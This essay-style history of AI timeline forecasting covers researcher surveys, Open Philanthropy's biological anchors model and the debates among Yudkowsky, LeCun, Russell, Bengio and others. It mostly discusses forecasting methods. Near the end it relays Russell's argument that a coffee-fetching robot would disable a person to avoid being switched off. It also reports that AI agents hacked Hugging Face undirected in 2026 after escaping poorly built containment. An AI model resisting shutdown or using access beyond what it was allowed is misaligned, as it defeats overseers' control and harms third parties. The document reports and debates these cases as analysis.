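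Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Compared with the average invited researcher, those in industry were 61% as likely to reply, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that most groups responded at similar rates. That summary is generous, because the survey under-represents highly cited researchers and those in industry, who work closest to the most advanced models.

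These gaps may not have mattered much, because most of the characteristics had little connection with people's forecasts. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the date for HLMI, though researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest. Enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the survey either, since only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. But comparing jobs and citations can't identify someone like Dreyfus, who has a similar record to his colleagues but declines to take part because he thinks the question is foolish.

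Critics also object to the people involved in the surveys. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, and its acknowledgements list several people prominent in effective altruism and AI forecasting, including Kokotajlo. Toby Ord had helped Müller and Bostrom word their questions, and Stuart Armstrong drew most of their graphs. Nobody has shown that any of these people distorted an answer. They are more likely to have influenced the choice of questions.

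O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, social scientists at University College London, make this criticism most directly in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They argue that the 2023 survey treated AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for the probability of human extinction leaves out other ways of thinking about risk and hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

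The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts defends this result by pointing out that three of its four wordings produced a median of 5% and the fourth 10%, so the answer doesn't depend on one phrase. But all four questions name the catastrophe and ask for a percentage, so this defense doesn't address the objection from University College London. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates gave much lower estimates of existential risk from AI if they saw the odds of other unlikely events before answering. Results from different versions of the question differed by a factor of almost a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might have been less affected.

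In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 replies. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and only about 5% finished it, so doubts about who took part apply at least as strongly here. When people were asked to write down their biggest worry about AI, malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named aligning or controlling AI. Overall, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks.

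The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about fake news, which is already a problem. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London survey is better evidence of what researchers think about, but it can't replace the forecasts it criticises because it gives no probability for a catastrophe and no date for AGI.

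### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast badly. Grace and colleagues accept this, and cite research in which specialists did poorly at predicting events in their own fields. They also infer from the wide disagreement among respondents that most of them must be wrong. They argue that AI researchers' guesses are still worth considering alongside hardware trends, economics and the views of experienced forecasters, because these researchers know the technology and have watched it develop.

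Grace and colleagues add that the average of many noisy guesses can be quite accurate. This is true when the errors cancel out, but if most researchers share the same mistake, surveying more of them won't correct it. The large sample in 2023 made AI Impacts more certain of what researchers believed, but it didn't make the researchers better at predicting.

### The AAAI survey and the latest evidence

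In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main professional bodies, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, O'Donovan and colleagues report. Scaling up means using more computing power and data to build larger versions of existing systems. In the same survey, 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

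The 76% figure is good evidence that most of these researchers doubted the common belief among AI companies that existing methods would be enough. It does not show that they thought AGI was far away, because the question was about a method and contained no date. Someone who expected a new idea to produce AGI by 2035 could have agreed with the majority, and so could someone who thought AGI was impossible.

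It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. Todd attributes recent progress to larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and software that lets them act as agents. A respondent who pictured only the first might have been much more doubtful than one who pictured all four. The sample of 475 members of a single association is also narrower than the thousands of authors in the AI Impacts surveys, but the AAAI's independence from the forecasting community makes its results a useful check.

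Researchers' views on policy may have changed since 2023. Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some of the difference may reflect the wording, because the 2023 question covered AI progress in general and offered no option to stop.

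## How an effective altruist funder modelled AI timelines, 2015 to 2022

Staff at Open Philanthropy read the early surveys of AI researchers and decided they were too weak to plan around. When they first examined AI risk, in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the field was tiny. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. By early 2022 Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion for all its causes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, and probably supplied most of the money in AI safety. In between, its staff wrote some of the most detailed AI timelines.

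### Why a funder needs dates

Philanthropy tends to produce results slowly, because much of its value comes from helping organisations and research fields grow. Karnofsky therefore argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that a funder should treat something 20 years away as urgent. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, AI would still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority.

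The date also affects which grants are worth making. Karnofsky had long taken seriously the objection that future AI would work so differently from existing systems that technical safety research done now would be useless. That objection is much weaker if transformative AI is 15 years away than if it is a century away. But paying for someone's doctorate achieves little if the technology arrives before they graduate.

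Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years (by 2036). He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support 10%, but highly confident only that it would support 1%. He relied mostly on long conversations with his technical advisers about recent progress and the remaining obstacles, and got little from surveys or hardware trends. He admitted that the conversations were undocumented and that he couldn't expect them to convince anyone else.

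Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the published evidence for Open Philanthropy in the same year. He concluded that people knew "very little" about timelines, and his own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years. He put little weight on forecasts that compared computers with the brain. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that survived outdoors and found its own energy.

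Four years later, Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast started from a comparison with the brain.

### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked on the forecast from May 2019 to July 2020. It is more than 200 pages long and remained a draft. She posted it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) and asked readers not to circulate its charts widely, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

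Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Growth would rise from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, doubling the economy within about four years.

Moravec and other earlier forecasters had asked when computers would be as powerful as a brain. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative program. Training is the process by which a program learns from data or practice, and it takes far more computation than running the program once. She measured computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic. In simplified form, her model looks for the first year t in which

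S(t) × P(t) ≥ C(t)

where S is the most that anyone will spend on one training run, P is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and C is the number of FLOP that training requires. The required amount falls over time as researchers find better algorithms.

To estimate C, Cotra started from a figure for the brain's computation that her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had worked out in 2020. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each carries about 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and reproducing the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. Cotra expected engineers to do somewhat worse than evolution, so her central guess for a transformative program was 10¹⁶.

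She then used six comparisons, which she called anchors, to estimate how much training such a program would need.

The lifetime anchor compares the computation needed to train a model with the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. Cotra doubted that engineers could soon build a learner as efficient as a child, and her median for this anchor was higher, at 10²⁸ FLOP.

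The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by every nervous system since the first ones evolved. If 10²¹ animals are alive at any time, mostly worms and other tiny creatures, and each nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second, the total over roughly a billion years (a little more than 10¹⁶ seconds) is about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three neural-network anchors use the brain only to set the size of the program. Cotra took the amount of training data from experiments showing how data needs grow as networks get larger. The remaining variable was the horizon length, which is how long the program must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A program that predicts the next word in a sentence gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run a company might have to compute for years to get each piece of feedback. Cotra considered short horizons of seconds to minutes, medium ones of hours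 to days, and long ones of weeks to years.

For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed a program with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. Such a program is very small, but training it would still take a lot of computation because she also assumed a long horizon.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* quotes her medians and her assumptions about algorithms. The table adds the weight she gave each anchor:

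| Anchor | Weight | Training FLOP required in 2020 | Time for the requirement to halve | Training FLOP required by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
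| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

She made cautious assumptions about how fast algorithms would improve. Her best evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed that halving would take two to three and a half years and that total improvement was limited, and both assumptions made her dates later.

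She estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double about every two years after that until it reached 1% of American GDP.

### From required computation to a year

These figures are enough to work out a date for the short-horizon anchor:

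1. By 2025 the price of computation has halved twice since 2020, so a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A budget of $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶.
2. The requirement has fallen from 10³¹ to about 3.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The budget is therefore too small by a factor of about 7,900, or roughly 13 doublings.
3. Each year, cheaper hardware supplies 0.4 of a doubling (1/2.5), higher spending 0.5 (1/2) and better algorithms 0.33 (1/3). Together they supply 1.23.
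4. Thirteen doublings at 1.23 a year take about ten and a half years, so the training run becomes affordable around the middle of 2035.

The date depends surprisingly little on the anchor while spending rises, algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. A requirement ten times higher would then delay the date by less than three years. Once spending has reached its ceiling and algorithms have stopped improving, only cheaper hardware is left, and the same increase would delay the date by more than eight years. The medium-horizon anchor, which starts 3,000 times higher, gives a date of about 2044 on the same assumptions. Even the evolution anchor becomes affordable around 2080 if hardware keeps improving at the same rate.

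Cotra used a wide probability distribution around each median. For every year she calculated the chance that each anchor's requirement would be affordable, multiplied it by the anchor's weight, and added up the results. This gave about 8% by 2030 and 17% by 2036. These are not quite forecasts of transformative AI, because someone might be able to afford a training run without knowing how to do it, but her forecasts were close to them. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gives her 2020 estimates as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

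In the same update, she moved her median to about 2040 and more than doubled her probability for 2036, to about 35%. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough for transformative AI, since it could quickly develop the other capabilities needed. She also gave more weight to short horizons, because programs that wrote code seemed to be learning to do useful work from quick feedback.

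### Semi-informative priors

In 2021 Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast AGI using almost no information about AI. He imagined someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded. This person would treat each year as another attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and would lower their estimate of that chance a little after every failure.

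They also need a starting guess. Davidson looked at how often other ambitious research programmes had succeeded, and one of his central choices was a 1 in 300 chance in the first year. After n failed years, his rule makes the chance for the next year 1 in (300 + n). Counting 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364. The chance of failing every year from 2021 to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 95.8%

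which leaves a 4.2% chance of success by 2036.

Sixty-four years of failure hardly affect this result, because they only lower the annual chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The starting guess has a much larger effect. A guess of 1 in 100 would give 8.9% by 2036, and 1 in 1,000 would give 1.5%. Davidson also tried counting attempts by the number of researchers or the amount of computing power instead of by years. Both had been growing quickly, so this put more attempts in the near future and raised the probability. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

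The method can't show that AGI is near, since it ignores all developments within the field. But it is a good answer to people who think AGI by 2036 is too extraordinary to take seriously. If someone who knows nothing about neural networks should already put the chance at 4% or 8%, then Karnofsky's 10% needs only a little extra evidence.

### Karnofsky's "most important century"

Karnofsky used both models in his 2021 essay series "The Most Important Century", on his blog Cold Takes. He mainly argued that AI could automate the work of scientists and engineers. New ideas would then come much faster, economic growth might explode, and humanity could reach technologies that would otherwise take thousands of years. Whoever or whatever was in control at that point might shape civilisation for a very long time, possibly across the galaxy. If such AI was likely before 2100, this could be the most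 important century in history.

His own probabilities for transformative AI were at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. His 50% date was ten years later than Cotra's because he also drew on the longer timelines from Davidson's work and from Grace's 2016 survey. He said he could sympathise with anyone who put the chance by 2060 between 25% and 75%.

These estimates came largely from Karnofsky's own staff, and he tried to show that outsiders had checked them. According to Cold Takes' *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*, machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, neuroscientists reviewed Carlsmith's, and academics who study probability reviewed Davidson's. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but Karnofsky didn't think the reports contradicted a clear expert consensus anywhere. He accepted that his conclusions also lacked the kind of expert consensus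 that supports action on climate change.

Even so, Karnofsky compared AI forecasting to climate science in a 2022 email to the economist Tyler Cowen, published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. He wrote that climate scientists' intricate arguments about numbers nobody can estimate well are no reason to dismiss their overall picture. Similarly, he argued, one could run the biological anchors analysis in many different ways and still find that transformative AI was likely this century. The comparison is limited because climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of measured temperatures, while Cotra had no earlier transformative AI to test her model against. Different versions of one model may also agree because they share the same mistake.

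### Yudkowsky's attack on biological analogies

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report in December 2021, in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". The trick, which Moravec had used in the 1980s, was to take a number from biology, find the year when computers would reach it, and treat that year as a forecast of AI. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computer programs use computation in such different ways that a figure for one is almost useless for estimating the other. In his view, evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP because it searched blindly, so that figure has little to do with how much computation engineers would need. He also objected to the assumption that algorithms would improve smoothly, because a single new idea could sharply reduce the computation required.

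He later summarised his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". If pressed on the direction of her error, he would say her timelines were too long.

Cotra's defenders answered that comparisons with nature work, at least roughly, in cases where the answer is known. Open Philanthropy had an eight-page document comparing natural and human-made versions of the same things, which usually differed by no more than a few orders of magnitude. Scott Alexander found this mildly convincing and wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the report changed his mind a little, assuming that the pattern would hold for intelligence and that computing power reliably drives progress in AI.

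Eight pages of comparison is thin support for a 200-page forecast. In the LessWrong thread, a researcher who considered biological anchors the best method then available said the comparison needed more examples, a stated rule for choosing what to measure, and a check on whether the gap had been the same size in 1950 or 2000. The researcher also found it unclear why Cotra mostly compared the size of a brain with the size of a network, rather than how much computation each uses to learn. The choice matters a great deal, because her long-horizon anchor requires ten billion times as much computation as her lifetime anchor.

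### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Even someone who accepts the biological comparison can object that Cotra had to guess most of the inputs. She acknowledged in her announcement that many of them "aren't pinned down well" and wrote that she had concentrated on the structure.

The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020 and mainly criticised what he called its "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). Cotra gave each anchor a weight and averaged the results. Roodman pointed out that Bayesian reasoning would instead combine two estimates of the same quantity into a single estimate closer to the more precise one. Averaging makes more sense if the anchors are rival theories and at most one can be right, but the result then depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement.

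The main defence of the model is that it makes its guesses explicit, so other people can dispute them. Muehlhauser had complained in 2016 that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for anyone to locate a disagreement. He sometimes changed a person's mind about one of their reasons, but their date rarely moved, so he suspected that the date had never been based on those reasons. Cotra's spreadsheet made such mismatches between reasons and dates much easier to notice. Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written on timelines and thought everyone should start from a version of it. For example, someone who believed that data was the bottleneck could enter a higher requirement and a slower rate of improvement.

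When Kokotajlo replaced Cotra's inputs with his own, he got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky cited this in 2025, arguing that if the same model could produce 2030 or 2050, people should admit that they start with an intuition and then choose inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could remember, using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

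Yudkowsky was right that a model this flexible is weak evidence for any particular year, but it did make the disagreement much more specific. In a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum in February 2021, someone asked Ajeya Cotra what she would have got wrong if transformative AI arrived in 2025. She answered that a program with about ten trillion adjustable numbers and a horizon of about one token (a short piece of text) must have been enough. The system would probably be a larger version of the programs that predict text or code, perhaps with some simple planning added. AI researchers could check each of those points long before the final date.

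Cotra's model also did not account for AI speeding up AI research before transformative AI arrived. Davidson added this feedback in a report published in January 2023 and got significantly shorter timelines.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's past beliefs

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (December 2025) accused Open Philanthropy and Oxford's effective altruists of having held bad beliefs about AI and letting those beliefs control how they spent their money. His examples were Cotra's median AI timeline of 30 years and a report in which Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%.

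Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each between 40% and 95%. Yudkowsky considers this a fallacy, because people who divide an event into many stages tend to make each stage too unlikely and end up with a product that is far too small. (Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.)

Yudkowsky said Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that these two reports represented the organization's view and would affect whether his institute, MIRI, got funding. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial amounts of money before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and said that evidence of Open Philanthropy tolerating dissent would not count. He compared its estimate of a 10% chance of early AI to one given by a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, who announces a 10% chance that it will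 go down within a week while someone else tries to get the passengers into lifeboats.

The Oxford part of the accusation did not hold up well. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that his own timelines had been wrong, but that Toby Ord's median in 2017 had been 15 years. Ord also answered Yudkowsky. He still had the results of an exercise he had run that year with well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their eight medians for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so five of the eight gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving within 17 years. Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10%, exactly Yudkowsky's threshold.

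The description was closer to the truth for Open Philanthropy itself. A researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre that it funded agreed that, if one had to assign beliefs to the organisation in 2020, they would be a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. Muehlhauser had rejected the idea of assigning it any beliefs. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that "no single institutional view exists", and that he had believed since 2010 that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill everyone. His belief is good evidence that senior staff disagreed with Carlsmith's 5%. But Cotra noted in 2020 that her conclusions didn't reflect the "institutional view" *yet*, which suggests that she, at least, thought there could be one.

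Several people disputed that the beliefs were bad. One pointed out that neither AGI nor extinction had happened, so nobody could score the forecasts. The researcher Matthew Barnett still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable, because Cotra's definition required a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which is a demanding milestone. His own median was 2045. Another commenter compared Cotra's record with that of Yudkowsky, who had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. The commenter reckoned that Cotra's forecast would look better if AI capable of killing everyone arrived after 2037. Yudkowsky replied that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong number. That position is hard to reconcile with making a bet, even one he had described as not very serious.

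Karnofsky partly conceded the point about timelines. By December 2025 he put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, and he thought Kokotajlo had been more correct than him in an earlier exchange. He denied that this made the grants wrong. He argued that a trader can decide whether to buy a stock without fully forecasting its price, and he had found a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 enough to justify urgent action. While he oversaw the work on AI risk, from 2016 to 2022, he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy.

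Karnofsky's 2016 essays are the best evidence for his defence because he wrote them long before anyone was arguing about blame. In them, he stated that a 10% chance of AI within 20 years was a reason to make the cause a high priority. One commenter went further and estimated that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, because staff thought they could influence those cases most.

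The median did have some influence, though. Kokotajlo had suggested in the 2021 question session that even persuading everyone to move from 2050 to 2032 might not change much. Cotra disagreed, saying it "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization". That reply fits badly with the claim that grant-makers were already acting as if AI might come early. Nobody in either thread checked individual grants to see which account fits them better. Commenters did discuss MIRI's funding, and one said that, according to Open Philanthropy's own write-up, it could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. If so, concern about reputation affected that decision, in addition to any forecast.

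Yudkowsky also suspected that researchers had told their funder what it wanted to hear. But the researcher from the Berkeley centre recalled that when he asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their opinion on a question, they refused to give it in case grantees adopted it. That is one person's experience, and he acknowledged that some researchers may have conformed anyway.

The evidence about publicity is mixed too. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. Davidson's report with shorter timelines came out only two months after ChatGPT, though an engineer who had worked on the report said that its basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report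 was nearly final before ChatGPT's release.

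## How AI researchers and ethicists responded, 2014 to 2024

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument that AI could be dangerous to a much wider audience than the forecasters and their funders. It became a bestseller endorsed by Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and journalists began asking AI researchers whether their work might wipe out humanity.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a machine more intelligent than its makers could do enormous harm by pursuing the wrong goal, and that people should start working on the problem well in advance. He wrote that no part of his argument depended on a breakthrough being near, or on anyone predicting its date precisely. Many AI researchers still took the book as a prediction that superhuman machines were close, and replied that they weren't.

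### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in 2015. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he had no idea how to work on it productively now.

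Ng also had a technical reason. Developers had by then trained English-to-Chinese translation programs on nearly all the text that existed in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but the programs still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

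Ng's comparison with Mars combines a claim about timing with a claim that early work is useless. LessWrong readers discussed both in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). One reader summarised the view of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, as that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so nobody should be confident of having enough time. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two writers who were worried about AI said they expected high-level machine intelligence later than most AI scientists did. They still wanted to start early because they thought making it safe would take several decades.

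This is a good answer on timing, but it doesn't address Ng's other claim. A problem that needs decades of work may still be impossible to work on until somebody knows what the machines will be like. Another LessWrong reader noticed that Ng had only said he couldn't see how to make progress, which was reasonable in 2015.

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, was less extreme about dates. He told Piatetsky in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (2014) that intelligent machines were clearly a matter of time. Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* that he thought they were still decades off.

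LeCun's main objection to the Singularity was that seemingly exponential progress may level off. In an interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said that the first part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, looks a lot like an exponential. On a standard sigmoid, progress that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the matching exponential, a gap too small to notice in messy data. LeCun was right that we can't infer from a few years of rapid growth that growth will continue, but nor can we tell where the ceiling is, and it could be far above human ability.

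### Etzioni's poll of AI researchers

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the debate needed data. In March 2016 the AAAI, the professional association whose members later doubted that scaling would produce AGI, sent a one-question survey for him to 193 of its fellows. These are researchers whom it honours for long and significant contributions. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied (41%):

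| Expected wait for superintelligence | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years | 67.5% |
| It will never come | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He added the last two rows together and reported that about 92% of the fellows put superintelligence beyond that horizon, a figure that the bioethics site BioEdge repeated. MIT Technology Review headlined his article with the claim that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

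Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Etzioni's poll hadn't asked about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had then used such answers as evidence that researchers saw no danger. They wrote that he could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

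The poll also didn't let respondents give probabilities. A fellow who saw a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2041, with a median estimate of 2060, would have had to choose "more than 25 years", as would one who expected it in the year 3000, even though only the first would have a reason to start preparing soon.

Dafoe and Russell also used a weak figure. They said more than half of the most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity. Only 29 people in that group had replied, and the 15% includes outcomes that are bad on balance but not catastrophic.

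Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he defended the poll as unique data. None of the fellows chose "in the next 10 years", and they were right about that, since no system met Bostrom's definition when that period ended in March 2026.

### The meetings in Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies, tried to bring the groups together in person. In January 2015 it held a private meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, company founders and people such as Bostrom who worried about the long term. It also published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". LeCun signed the letter, and Musk gave $10 million for such research. The letter gave no date for human-level AI, so researchers who expected it in twenty years and those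 who expected it in a century could both sign.

The institute's second meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles. The organisers kept only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. The participants agreed that there was no consensus on timing, and that people should therefore avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become.

These meetings made it respectable for AI researchers to work on safety but did not settle how urgent that work was. According to Timelines Wiki, Mark Zuckerberg, LeCun's employer, publicly dismissed worries about AI later in 2017, while Musk kept repeating them.

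### The robot that fetches coffee

By 2019 LeCun was arguing that advanced AI would be fairly easy to control whenever it came. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio answered on Facebook, and a LessWrong user preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

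Russell replied that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else, and that a person has some probability p of switching it off first. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables the person, so disabling the person is the better choice whenever p is above zero.

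LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards. If the designers add a penalty h for harming someone, disabling the person is worth 1 − h, and the robot leaves them alone if h is larger than p. He added that designers could correct a bad objective when they noticed it, and build a second, specialised machine to stop the first.

The penalty works for harms the designers have thought of. Russell's example of designers missing a harm was Facebook, which had set its software to maximise clicks and later had to stop. LeCun saw the episode as proof that companies can fix their mistakes. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem but that Russell wouldn't, because the remaining 0.1% might be a catastrophe.

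LeCun's confidence depended on developers being competent. In 2019 he argued that only incompetent developers would leave out proper safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. LeCun blamed the people in charge, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He said the agents had done exactly what they were asked, and that the closed environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable", and they may well be, but he now says many AI laboratories don't understand the basics of cybersecurity.

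### The letters of 2023

The argument changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and thousands of others signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

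In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* lists Bengio, his fellow deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, an American congressman and a former president of Estonia among the statement's signatories. Amodei signed too. Because the statement included no date and no demand to stop anything, people who wanted a pause and people who were building the systems could both support it.

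Hinton and Bengio attracted the most attention because they had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for the methods behind these systems. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He now guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

Hinton had spent years trying to make computers learn more like brains, but came to think that computers already had one great advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share all of it, while people pass on what they know slowly, mostly in words.

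Bengio started out more skeptical. In 2015 a LessWrong reader listed him with LeCun and Ng among the serious researchers who thought the risk was overhyped. In the 2019 debate he said that machines able to outwit our safeguards were probably not coming in the near future, though he thought it wasn't too early to start research. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he and others had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might be only a few years or a couple of decades away.

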